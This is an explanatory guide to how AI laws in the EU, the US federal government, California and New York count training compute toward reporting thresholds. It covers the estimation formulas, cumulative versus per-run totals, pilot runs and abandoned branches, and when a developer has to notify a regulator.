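# When a training run begins and ends for regulatory reporting

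## What a training run is and why reporting laws depend on its limits

A training run is the process of producing an AI model from data, usually on thousands of specialised chips over weeks or months. Several laws place duties on a developer once the computation used to produce a model passes a fixed number of operations. The threshold is 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act, for example, and 10^26 in US rules. The total depends on where the count begins and ends. Developers build large models in stages, restart training, reuse parts of older models and keep changing models after release, so two careful people counting the same project can reach different totals.

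The difference now has consequences in Europe. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

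### How developers build a large model

A model consists of a fixed pattern of calculations (the architecture) and the numbers used in them (the parameters). A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the model predicts the next token of a passage (the forward pass). The software measures the error, works backwards through the model to find how much each parameter contributed to it (the backward pass), and adjusts the parameters slightly.

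Both passes consist almost entirely of multiplying and adding decimal numbers. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) warns against confusing this total with a chip's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. An NVIDIA A100 chip can perform 312 trillion FLOP per second, so a week at that speed adds up to about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

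Most developers publish little about how their compute divides between stages. Meta is a partial exception. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by its Llama Team, describes the making of Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, in enough detail to follow each stage.

Before training its flagship model, Meta trained smaller models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters, on budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, and fitted a curve to the results. Extending the curve to the planned budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP suggested training a model of 402 billion parameters on 16.55 trillion tokens of text. Meta used other small models to help choose the mixture of data. The flagship's size and data depended on these smaller models, but it used none of their parameters.

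Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training proper, used 15.6 trillion tokens and up to 16,384 chips. During this stage, Meta raised the share of non-English text, added more mathematics and more recent web pages, and cut back sources that had turned out to be poor. Throughout, the software saved checkpoints, copies of the model's state from which training can resume after a fault. A developer can also start two different models from the same checkpoint.

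Continued pretraining is further large-scale training of a model that has already been through pretraining. Meta used about 800 billion tokens for this work and increased the length of text the model could handle from 8,000 tokens to 128,000 in six steps. The boundary between pretraining and continued pretraining is unclear even in Meta's paper, which in one place describes this work as a stage that follows standard pretraining and in another lists it as one of the three stages of pretraining. Meta then trained the model briefly on high-quality data and averaged several checkpoints from that final stage to produce the finished pretrained model.

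Meta turned the result into an assistant through six rounds of post-training. In each round, people compared answers from different versions of the model, and Meta used the comparisons to train a separate scoring model. The latest chat model then generated between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt, and the scoring model selected the best. Meta trained the main model on these answers and on other data, much of it also generated by models, then trained it directly on the human preferences.

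Post-training has come to use a larger share of the computation. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, an expert report to the European Commission that shares its main title with Heim and Koessler's paper, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) make what they call an educated guess that Llama's supervised fine-tuning took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of pretraining. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, they cite a post-training share of about 20%. Epoch AI, a research group, says pretraining made up 90–99% of the total when legislators drafted the AI Act, and that developers have since come to rely on other methods that can also use a lot of compute. With a share of 20%, counting post-training can decide whether a model passes a threshold, which was much less likely at 1%.

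Work on a model can continue after its release. Meta published Llama 3 in two sizes in April 2024, and in July it published Llama 3.1, which included new versions of both that could handle longer texts and more languages. Meta used its larger 405-billion-parameter model to improve these versions during post-training.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

The first estimate comes from the model's design. In a forward pass each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so the pass costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. The backward pass costs about twice as much, which adds 4. Training therefore takes about 6 FLOP for every parameter and every token:

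training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. It leaves out some computation that grows with text length. Erben and colleagues included this computation and got 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, a difference of about 6%.

The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters. If such a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion of them for each token, the correct figure is 50 billion, and using the trillion would overstate the total twentyfold. The formula remains the standard approximation, and *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies it in this form to a list of recent open models.

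The second estimate comes from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time in seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical peak speed that training achieves. It is typically between 20% and 60%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. Meta achieved 38–43%. Peak speed depends on the number format, because chips process shorter numbers faster. NVIDIA lists its H100 chip at 989 trillion operations a second in one common format (BF16) and 1,979 trillion in a shorter one (FP8), so using the wrong figure makes an estimate wrong by a factor of two.

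The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the AI Act but do not bind providers, include a worked example. An unnamed model with one billion parameters used 370,000 hours of H100 time. The formula needs only this product of chips and hours, not the two figures separately. At 3,600 seconds an hour, 989 trillion operations a second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

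By the design formula, a model with one billion parameters would need more than 100 trillion training tokens to reach 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, while the largest figure in the *UberWeb* list is 36 trillion. Either the chips were far less busy than the Commission assumed, or much of their time went on something other than updating this model's parameters. The hardware formula does not show which, because it counts everything the chips did, including work that a law might exclude. The design formula counts only the stages entered into it. The gap between the two estimates is usually much smaller. Across 23 models for which Erben and colleagues had both, they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

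### Why legislators chose compute

A law meant to identify powerful models early needs a measure that is available early. Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, because they have to reserve chips and settle the model's size by then. Capability tests have to wait until the model is trained, and user counts until it is released. The AI Act's expectation that developers will know in advance whether they will exceed its compute threshold relies on this early planning.

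Heim and Koessler give further reasons for basing thresholds on compute. More compute has generally meant more capable models, and capability is a rough guide to how much harm a model could do. Developers have less reason to evade a threshold by cutting compute, because doing so will generally leave them with a weaker model. Compute also rises with cost, so the burden stays on companies that can afford large projects. It is easy to calculate, and outsiders can check it because the owner of a data centre knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, without seeing the model's design.

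The European Commission (2025) also notes that compute combines the number of parameters and the amount of data into one figure, so a law needs one threshold instead of two. Few people defend compute as more than a proxy for capability. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, treats it as a useful proxy until direct measures of capability mature, and Epoch AI argues that the proxy has already weakened.

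Nearly all of these advantages depend on everyone counting the same thing. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) proposes that companies disclose, ahead of a large run, when they expect training to begin and end and how much compute they expect to use. A company can give those dates only after somebody has decided whether training includes the small experiments and the sixth round of post-training. The data-centre owner has a similar problem, because it can confirm chip-hours but cannot know which model they were used for.

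### Per-run, per-model and per-developer triggers

Legal duties can attach to a training run, a model or a developer. A per-run trigger is based on the size of one training run. A per-model trigger is based on the total of everything that went into one model, across all its training runs. A per-developer trigger is based on the company as a whole, for instance its total compute or revenue.

Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and a company uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP to pretrain a base model. A year later, it trains the saved checkpoint with another 4 × 10^25 FLOP and releases the result as Model A. It also trains Model B from scratch with 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

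| Trigger | Figures to compare with 10^26 | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Per-run | 7 × 10^25, 4 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25, each alone | No duty |
| Per-model | Model A: 1.1 × 10^26; Model B: 5 × 10^25 | Duty for Model A only |
| Per-developer (total compute) | 1.6 × 10^26 | Duty on the company, covering both models |

The arithmetic is the same in every row, and the company has done nothing unusual. The triggers also differ in how a company could avoid them. Under the first, it could divide its work into more runs. The second prevents this but requires the company to trace a model's ancestry, which is hard if the checkpoint came from someone else. Under the third, dividing the work doesn't help unless the company moves some of it into a separate firm.

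### The engineer's run and the legal unit

Engineers use "run" loosely, often to mean a job, which is a program that starts on a cluster of chips and later stops. Jobs on large clusters stop often. During 54 days of pretraining Llama 3.1 405B, Meta recorded 466 interruptions. It had planned 47 of them, some to change the configuration or the data. Faulty hardware caused most of the unplanned ones. After each interruption, training could resume from a checkpoint.

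Meta's figures allow a rough estimate of the computation done between interruptions. With 16,384 chips each performing 400 trillion operations a second for 90% of the time, the average stretch lasted under three hours and used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is well under a hundredth of the EU threshold, though the model as a whole used almost four times the threshold. Nobody proposes counting each stretch as a separate run, but if a law leaves "training run" undefined, it is unclear which stretches should be combined. Two jobs separated by a chip failure plainly belong together. Two separated by a change of data probably do as well, since Meta made such changes in the middle of pretraining. The answer is much less clear after a gap of six months, a new cluster and a new product name, even though the technical step of loading a checkpoint and continuing to train is identical.

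One remedy is to define the run by its purpose. A footnote to the European Commission's guidelines describes the "large pre-training run" as the foundational run, on a large amount of data, that builds a model's general capabilities. Smaller experiments may come before it, and fine-tuning may come after. A developer cannot make the run smaller by stopping and restarting the job, because its purpose stays the same. However, a run's purpose is harder to determine from a log than its start time, and the definition works best when one stage is clearly foundational. Erben and colleagues observe that continuous and multi-stage training make the idea of a discrete run increasingly ambiguous. A developer that trains the same model year after year, releasing a checkpoint whenever one is good enough, may have no single foundational run.

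## Identify which law applies and what it counts

A developer whose training has no obvious first or last day still has to compare a total with a threshold, and what counts toward that total depends on the applicable law. The EU's AI Act counts all the computation that went into a model. A 2024 US Commerce Department proposal applied its threshold to single training runs. California's law adds the computation used for a developer's later changes to that of the original run. The laws also differ in who must report and what triggers the duty. Many discussions still mention the Commerce proposal and a US executive order, but neither has legal force today.

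### The EU threshold

Under the AI Act, a developer must first decide whether its model is a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can competently perform a wide range of different tasks. If it is, the developer must then decide whether it also presents "systemic risk", a label the Act reserves for the most advanced models. Compute matters in both decisions. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure.

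The Act gives no compute figure for general-purpose models, so the European Commission gave one in its 2025 guidelines. A model probably qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from a text prompt. The figure is only an indication, so a model below it can still qualify if it is widely capable. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP does not qualify if it can only transcribe speech.

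The Act itself sets the compute threshold for systemic risk. Article 51(2), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" once the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. Capabilities are high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

The text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page allows a provider to contest this presumption by arguing, when it notifies the Commission, that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. Under the guidelines, weak benchmark results may support this argument because they bear on whether the model is among the most advanced. Pointing to safety measures will not help, because in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still has the risks they are meant to control. The provider's duties continue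 while the Commission considers the arguments.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, based on factors such as its number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can use. The extra duties may therefore still apply to a model below the threshold, but its provider has no duty to notify on the basis of compute.

The Act's preamble, not Article 51, explains what "cumulative" covers. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, the total includes computation used in activities and methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law, but they do not create duties on their own.

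The Commission's guidelines turn the recital into a general rule that a provider should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This includes anything that directly contributes to updating the parameters. The Commission gives examples of what to include and exclude rather than an exhaustive list, because training methods change too quickly. The exclusions include running tests on a finished model and research that improves the model only through what the researchers learned from it.

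Whether compute counts depends on the developer's intent under the recital and on what the compute contributed under the guidelines. The two tests usually lead to the same result, but they differ when a company trains a branch of a model in the hope of improving it, gets nothing useful and discards the branch. The company intended to enhance the model's capabilities, but the work contributed nothing to them. A provider can therefore justify leaving out this compute more easily under the guidelines' wording than under the recital's.

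Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on its own reading. A provider that follows the guidelines is therefore unlikely to face a dispute with the Commission over method. A provider that departs from them should have an argument it would be willing to put to the Court.

### Two totals for the same model

The guidelines use "training compute" in two senses. For a model without systemic risk, it means only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. For a model with systemic risk, and for deciding whether a model belongs in that class, it means the larger cumulative amount.

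Suppose a company uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP to update a model's parameters and another 2 × 10^24 to generate private training data. The company compares only the first figure with the 10^23 threshold to decide whether the model is general-purpose. It adds the two figures to decide whether the model presents systemic risk, and the total of 1.1 × 10^25 exceeds the 10^25 threshold. If the company left out the data generation, it would wrongly place the model below the systemic-risk threshold.

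A company therefore needs records from which it can calculate both figures. If it logged only parameter updates, it could correctly determine whether its model is general-purpose, but in this example it would get the model's systemic-risk status wrong.

### What the EU treats as one model

A cumulative total also needs a rule about which work belongs to which model. Developers reuse checkpoints, average them and train new versions from old ones, and the Commission accepts that this makes it hard to say where a model ends. It therefore defines "model" broadly, in terms of a lifecycle.

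The lifecycle begins when the large pretraining run begins. All later development by the provider or on its behalf belongs to the same model, even after release. If a company pretrains a base model in January, turns it into an assistant in May and publishes an improved assistant in November, the Commission treats all three as stages of one model. Separate rules apply to a different company that modifies the model.

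This also means that the provider keeps and updates one set of technical documentation for the model and has to assess systemic risk continuously throughout the lifecycle. A provider whose early estimate was below 10^25 has to keep tracking its compute, because later work might take the same model over the threshold.

The compute count may start before the model's lifecycle does. For example, a company may generate private training data months before pretraining begins. Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities to include and does not limit this to data generated after pretraining has started. The lifecycle determines which model the compute belongs to, while the general counting rule determines which compute to add. A company that starts counting on the first day of pretraining may therefore leave out compute that the law includes.

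The recital and the Commission's guidelines are also hard to reconcile on when counting ends. The recital refers to capabilities enhanced "prior to deployment". In the guidelines, the Commission asks providers to monitor compute throughout the model's lifecycle, which continues for as long as they develop and offer the model, so it evidently thinks a model can reach the threshold after release.

The broad definition can also benefit providers. Providers that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this transition to the model's entire lifecycle. A provider that keeps improving its old model therefore appears to keep the later deadline, even for a version released in 2026. A replacement pretrained from scratch is a new model and does not get the later deadline.

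### Who reports in the EU

The provider must notify. A provider is whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. If company A hires company B to train a model and then releases it in the EU under its own name, A is the provider, wherever it is based and whether or not it charges for the model.

Placing a model on the market includes offering it for download, through a programming interface or inside a chatbot. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. But the Commission also considers a model to be placed on the market when a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU.

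If a developer supplies its model only outside the EU, but a customer builds it into a product and sells that product in the EU, the developer is normally still the provider. The customer becomes the provider instead if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded use in the EU. A developer that relies on supplying its model only outside the EU to avoid the Act should therefore put this exclusion in writing.

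Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will, which may be before training ends. They submit the notification through EU SEND, a secure document platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

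### The 2026 amendments left the count alone

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026. Much of it concerns other parts of the Act, such as the main requirements for high-risk AI systems, which it postpones to December 2027 for one group of systems and August 2028 for another.

The regulation lists its changes in the order of the Act's articles and skips from Article 50 to Article 56. Articles 51 and 52 therefore keep their earlier wording, as do the articles that set out providers' duties. The change to Article 56 affects how the Commission assesses codes of practice, the voluntary documents that providers can use to show compliance. It does not concern compute. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* also concludes that the regulation does not suspend or defer the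 obligations for general-purpose models.

The European Commission still publishes the July 2025 version of its guidelines. It may revise them in response to court rulings, enforcement experience or changes in technology, so a provider should check the Commission's page again before filing.

The 10^25 threshold is easier to change than the counting rule. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary, which it can do by delegated act, without a new law from Parliament and the member states. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26, because the present figure would capture older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They wanted the threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to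 one. The consolidated text of 27 July still has 10^25. Raising the threshold would put fewer models above it, but providers would still have to decide what "cumulative" includes.

### Two questions for doubtful cases

The phrase "contributed to the model's capabilities" leaves a lot to judgement. Erben and colleagues proposed a more exact test in a report for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. The report is an outside study and does not represent the Commission's position, but it is useful for cases that the guidelines leave open.

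Their starting point is to count all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the final model. For any technique whose status is unclear, the developer asks:

1. Does the operation itself change the parameters of the model that the developer will deploy?
2. Does it produce training inputs tailored to this model, which would have come out differently at another point in its training?

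If the answer to either question is yes, the computation counts. Other computation is excluded because its products could be reused. A company can train any number of models on an ordinary dataset, so the experts see no reason to count the computation used to make the dataset toward any one of them.

Many stages of Llama 3.1 405B's development are easy to classify under this test. Pretraining, training on longer texts and supervised fine-tuning all count because they updated the model's parameters. The small models that Meta trained to choose the flagship's size don't count, because training them neither updated the flagship's parameters nor produced training inputs that depended on its state.

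The question about model-specific inputs matters most when a model learns from its own attempts. The experts' example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. For each move, searching through possible continuations took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on the resulting move took about 10^11 FLOP. A count of parameter updates alone would therefore include less than 0.2% of the computation.

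The search still counts, because its results depended on how well the program played at that moment. The board positions would be much less useful for training a different program. The experts add that language-model training is starting to use similar self-play methods, which may also use much more computation to produce attempts than to learn from them.

Their other example is less tidy. It concerns Tülu 405B, a language model from the research institute AllenAI, and a technique called direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The process has several steps:

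- AllenAI collects prompts, and both outside models and the model in training answer them.
- Another capable model grades the answers, and AllenAI pairs good answers with bad ones.
- The model in training, in the state it has reached before this stage, assigns a probability to each answer in the pairs.
- Training compares those probabilities with new ones from the changing model and updates its parameters.

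The experts treat the prompts, answers, grades and pairs as reusable data. They treat both sets of probabilities as specific to this model, and the update itself clearly counts.

Some of those answers, however, came from the model in training, so they depended on its state when it wrote them, just as AlphaGo Zero's self-play positions depended on that program's state. Calling the answers reusable makes sense if what matters is how much value the data would lose in training another model, because a good answer is useful to many models and a self-play position is much less so. But the numbered questions don't cover loss of value. A developer would count the answers if it applied those questions literally, but leave them out if it followed the Tülu example.

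Meta's post-training raises the same problem, because Llama's training data included answers from the model's latest version. The literal reading fits this case better, since Meta generated new answers in every round.

The Commission's guidelines avoid the difficulty because they count generating private training data whether or not it depended on the model's current state.

Erben and colleagues also propose that developers should not have to track techniques in detail if together they used less than 20% of total training compute, unless the regulator asks. They chose 20% because estimates of the same model's compute already differ by about that much from their recommended average, and because thresholds distinguish between powers of ten.

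Near a threshold, the exemption could still determine whether the total appears to cross it. If a developer tracks 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the untracked remainder is just under a fifth of the total, the true total is close to 1.125 × 10^25. The guidelines contain no such exemption from the count, so a provider near the threshold should measure the small items too.

### The US federal rules that lapsed

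The US federal government moved from counting by model to counting by run within a year. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The order applied these thresholds to each model but did not explain how to add up the operations from different stages of training.

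The reference to integers is a small difference from EU law, which mentions only floating-point operations. Chips can do some AI arithmetic in whole numbers. The Commission tells providers to count all operations equally, whatever their floating-point precision. This covers lower-precision formats, but whether it also covers integer operations is debatable.

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls, proposed a rule to carry out the order. Companies would have had to notify the bureau if they were conducting, or planned to conduct within six months, "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations. Owning a large enough computing cluster would also have required notification by itself.

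The proposal defined training broadly, as any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power, so both pretraining and fine-tuning could be training runs. But the definition leaves unclear whether successive stages count as one run or several. On one reading, pretraining and a later round of reinforcement learning are two processes, and a company compares each with the 10^26 threshold. On another, everything from the first update to the finished model is one process. The words "any" and "run" favour the first reading, and the proposal set out no method for adding runs together.

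The department never had to choose, because President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. The proposed rule never became binding, and no federal duty to report training compute appears to have replaced it. In December 2025 Trump signed another order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so developers still have to read the state laws.

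### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to a "frontier model", a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Unlike the federal texts, it specifies that the total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model.

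California's rule is cumulative. Its list covers types of training and modification but, unlike the EU's recital 111, does not mention generating synthetic data. Since the statute only specifies what the total "shall include", a regulator could argue that the list is deliberately incomplete. A developer could answer that generating data is not training, fine-tuning or modifying anything. A company close to 10^26 operations would be safer counting the compute it uses to generate synthetic data.

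A company becomes a frontier developer when it has trained a frontier model, or has started training one and intends to use enough compute to qualify. Planned compute therefore counts from the start of training, as it does under the EU's law. The law sets no end date for the count, and compute used for later modifications is added to the total.

SB 53 does not require a developer to notify the state just because a training run crosses 10^26, which is the largest practical difference from the EU. The developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates, must also publish a safety framework and send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal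 use. Reporting duties therefore depend on both the model and the developer's revenue, so a small company and a large one can owe different reports for identical models.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, along with some distilled models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it, and her office said the result builds on California's framework. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers, those with revenue above $500 million, to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

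Many summaries of the RAISE Act date from 2025 and repeat the cost test from the original bill, so a developer preparing for January should use the amended statute's definition of a frontier model.

### One model, two answers

Suppose a company pretrains a model with 8.5 × 10^25 operations. Six months later it uses another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, bringing the total to 1.05 × 10^26, and releases the resulting model in California and the EU.

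On the narrower reading of the Commerce proposal, the company would have had nothing to report, because neither run exceeds 10^26 operations. Under SB 53, the model is a frontier model because the two runs together exceed 10^26. The total passes that threshold three-quarters of the way through the reinforcement learning, but a company that planned this work from the beginning was a frontier developer from the start of pretraining. In the EU, the model passes the 10^25 threshold before pretraining is one-eighth complete.

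How often would the per-run and cumulative rules disagree? Let T be the threshold, C the model's total compute, and s the share of that total used after pretraining. Suppose that pretraining is a single run and the largest one. It then uses (1 − s) × C. A cumulative rule applies when C is greater than T, while a per-run rule applies only when (1 − s) × C is greater than T. The rules disagree when:

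T < C < T / (1 − s)

If 1% of all compute is used after pretraining, close to the experts' estimate for Llama's supervised fine-tuning, the gap runs from 10^26 to about 1.01 × 10^26, and few models would fall inside it. At the 20% the experts cite for DeepSeek-R1, the gap extends to 1.25 × 10^26, and at 50% it would reach 2 × 10^26. A drafter in 2023 could treat "model" and "training run" as nearly interchangeable, but the choice of word matters more as developers move computation out of pretraining.

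### The laws side by side

| Law or text | Threshold | Unit counted | Start | End | Who reports | When | Legal status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Articles 51–52 and recital 111 | 10^25 floating-point operations | Model, cumulatively | No date given; covers work intended to enhance capabilities | Deployment, according to the recital | Provider | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it | Articles binding; recital guides interpretation |
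| European Commission guidelines, July 2025 | Same 10^25 | Model, with all compute that contributes to capabilities | Lifecycle starts with the large pretraining run; some earlier compute can count | Monitoring continues throughout the lifecycle | Provider | Same deadline, possibly before training ends | Not binding, but the basis for Commission enforcement |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations; 10^23 for mainly biological sequence data | Model | Not stated | Not stated | Companies developing or intending to develop covered models | On an ongoing basis | Revoked January 2025 |
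| US Commerce Department proposal, 2024 | 10^26 operations | Training run | Not stated | Not stated | US companies conducting or planning such a run | Quarterly, including runs planned within six months | Never became a final rule |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Model, including later fine-tuning and modifications | Original training run | No closing date | Frontier developer; more duties above $500 million revenue | At deployment and after critical safety incidents; periodic risk summaries from large developers | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
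| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 operations | Model, within a framework based on California's | See amended definition | See amended definition | Large developers with revenue above $500 million | Safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

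## Fix the start: pilot runs, failed runs and the date of notification

Once a company knows which law applies, it must determine when to start counting computation and when to notify a regulator. EU law treats these dates separately. Most pilot runs never count toward the total, and the duty to notify usually arises before pretraining begins.

### Work backwards from the finished model

The easiest way to find where the count starts is to trace the finished model's parameters back through earlier checkpoints to the random numbers with which the developer started. All training along this line counts. In the EU, so does generating any private data the developer trained the model on. The count therefore starts with the first update on the line or the generation of the first such data, whichever came earlier.

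Pilot runs mostly don't count as part of the training run. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) exclude compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". Examples include exploratory research that leads to a more efficient training technique and a failed data-generation experiment whose results the developer discards.

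The guidelines give no reason for this exclusion, but Erben and colleagues argue that experiments advance the field in general, and that a new model benefits from them much as it benefits from insights in other people's earlier work. A developer may also use the lesson from one experiment in ten later models, and there is no obvious way to decide how much of the experiment to count toward each.

Pilot runs often add little compute. The largest budget for Meta's pilot models was 10^22 FLOP, so even a hundred pilots of that size would have used less than 3% of the compute used to pretrain the flagship model. But those hundred pilots would equal a tenth of the 10^25 threshold, enough to take a company whose total is otherwise just under the threshold over it.

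The word "only" limits the exclusion. If the developer uses a pilot's parameters as the starting point for the large model, the Commission counts the compute that trained them. If the developer trains the large model on private text that the pilot generated, the compute used to generate it counts too. A developer may therefore have to add a pilot's compute to the total long after the pilot ended, depending on how it later uses the pilot.

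"By humans" is harder to apply. Suppose a program trains 200 small models, picks the setting that worked best and starts the main run with it, without anyone looking at the results. No human has learnt anything, so on a literal reading the exclusion doesn't apply. But the large model received only a setting, just as it would have if a researcher had typed it in. The two questions that Erben and colleagues propose for doubtful cases give a clearer answer. The search neither updated the final parameters nor produced training inputs for them, so it is excluded. That seems the better result, though a provider can't be sure the Commission would agree.

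### Abandoned branches

A developer may also start several branches from one checkpoint and keep only one. Erben and colleagues recommend ignoring the discarded branches, even though they can use a lot of compute, because they contribute nothing to the final parameters.

Leaving out the compute of discarded branches is easy to accept when a branch fails, but harder when the developer planned to train several and release the best. Suppose a company spends 6 × 10^24 FLOP on a shared first stage, then trains three branches with 3 × 10^24 each and releases the best one. The shared stage and the released branch total 9 × 10^24, just below the EU threshold. Counting all three branches brings the total to 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it.

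The European Commission has considered a similar choice about data. If a model generates 100 private samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the Commission considers it necessary for creating the selected 10. The same reasoning could apply to the branches, since there too the extra compute gave the developer options to choose from. The winning branch would have had the same parameters without the other two, but the 10 selected samples would also have had the same words without the other 90.

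However, the guidelines apply this reasoning only to synthetic data, and they exclude work that contributes nothing but lessons, which arguably covers learning which branch is best. The experts' recommendation also supports leaving out the losing branches, and that is safe enough for ordinary failed branches. But a provider that would cross the threshold only by counting the losing branches of a planned competition should probably notify anyway, or at least record its reasons for not notifying.

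### Crashes and rollbacks

Neither the Commission nor the experts give a specific rule for crashes, but their general rules are enough to work one out. After a crash, the developer repeats the work done since the last checkpoint. A failure comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints, so:

share of work repeated ≈ (time between checkpoints ÷ 2) ÷ time between failures

With a failure every three hours, roughly Meta's rate, and a checkpoint every ten minutes, the repeated share is about 3%. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures reduced utilisation in Llama 3's training by only 1%. They also put the failure rate on a cluster of 100,000 chips at about one every 30 minutes. With checkpoints still ten minutes apart, the repeated share would rise to 17%, so a developer with a cluster that large has good reason to save checkpoints more often.

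When steps are lost and repeated, it makes sense to count the work once, because the lost steps didn't contribute to the surviving copy of the parameters. The Commission's exclusion of "recomputation of activations" supports this. In recomputation, chips save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again when needed, and the Commission doesn't count the second calculation.

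Engineers sometimes return to an earlier checkpoint on purpose. If the model's error shoots up on day 20, they may go back to the checkpoint from day 15, remove the suspect data and continue from there. The five discarded days contribute nothing to the final model except what the engineers learned about the data. On a cluster that performs 7 × 10^23 FLOP a day, they amount to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the EU threshold.

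A hardware estimate includes the lost days unless the provider subtracts them, which requires a log showing which checkpoint each job started from. Without that log, it is safer to leave the lost days in.

### When the EU deadline starts

Article 52 of the AI Act, as given on the European Commission's page, requires providers to give notice "without delay" and within two weeks at most. The two weeks usually start when the provider learns that the model will pass the threshold, rather than when it does. According to Recital 112, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers can know this early because they allocate compute in advance.

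The European Commission therefore asks providers to estimate the model's cumulative compute before they start the large pretraining run. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it is below, they should closely monitor actual and expected compute.

The estimate covers more than pretraining. A company that plans 8 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining and 3 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning expects a total of 1.1 × 10^25, so it has to notify before a pretraining run that would not reach the threshold by itself.

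Sources differ on how sure a company must be before it has to notify. The Act refers to knowledge that the model "will" meet the threshold. The Commission uses looser wording and may expect notice once the provider can reasonably foresee that this is "reasonably likely". Erben and colleagues use "reasonable certainty" and ask regulators to define it. A company that thinks it has a 60% chance of extending a run past 10^25 doesn't know that the model will meet the threshold, but meeting it is reasonably likely. A cautious provider would follow the Commission's wording.

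US export-control law defines knowledge more fully, and the 2024 Commerce Department proposal adopted that definition. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something will happen, and a regulator can infer that awareness when a person wilfully avoids the facts. The EU rule has no such clause, but the Commission's request for an estimate before pretraining has much the same effect, because a provider that follows it cannot remain ignorant by skipping the calculation.

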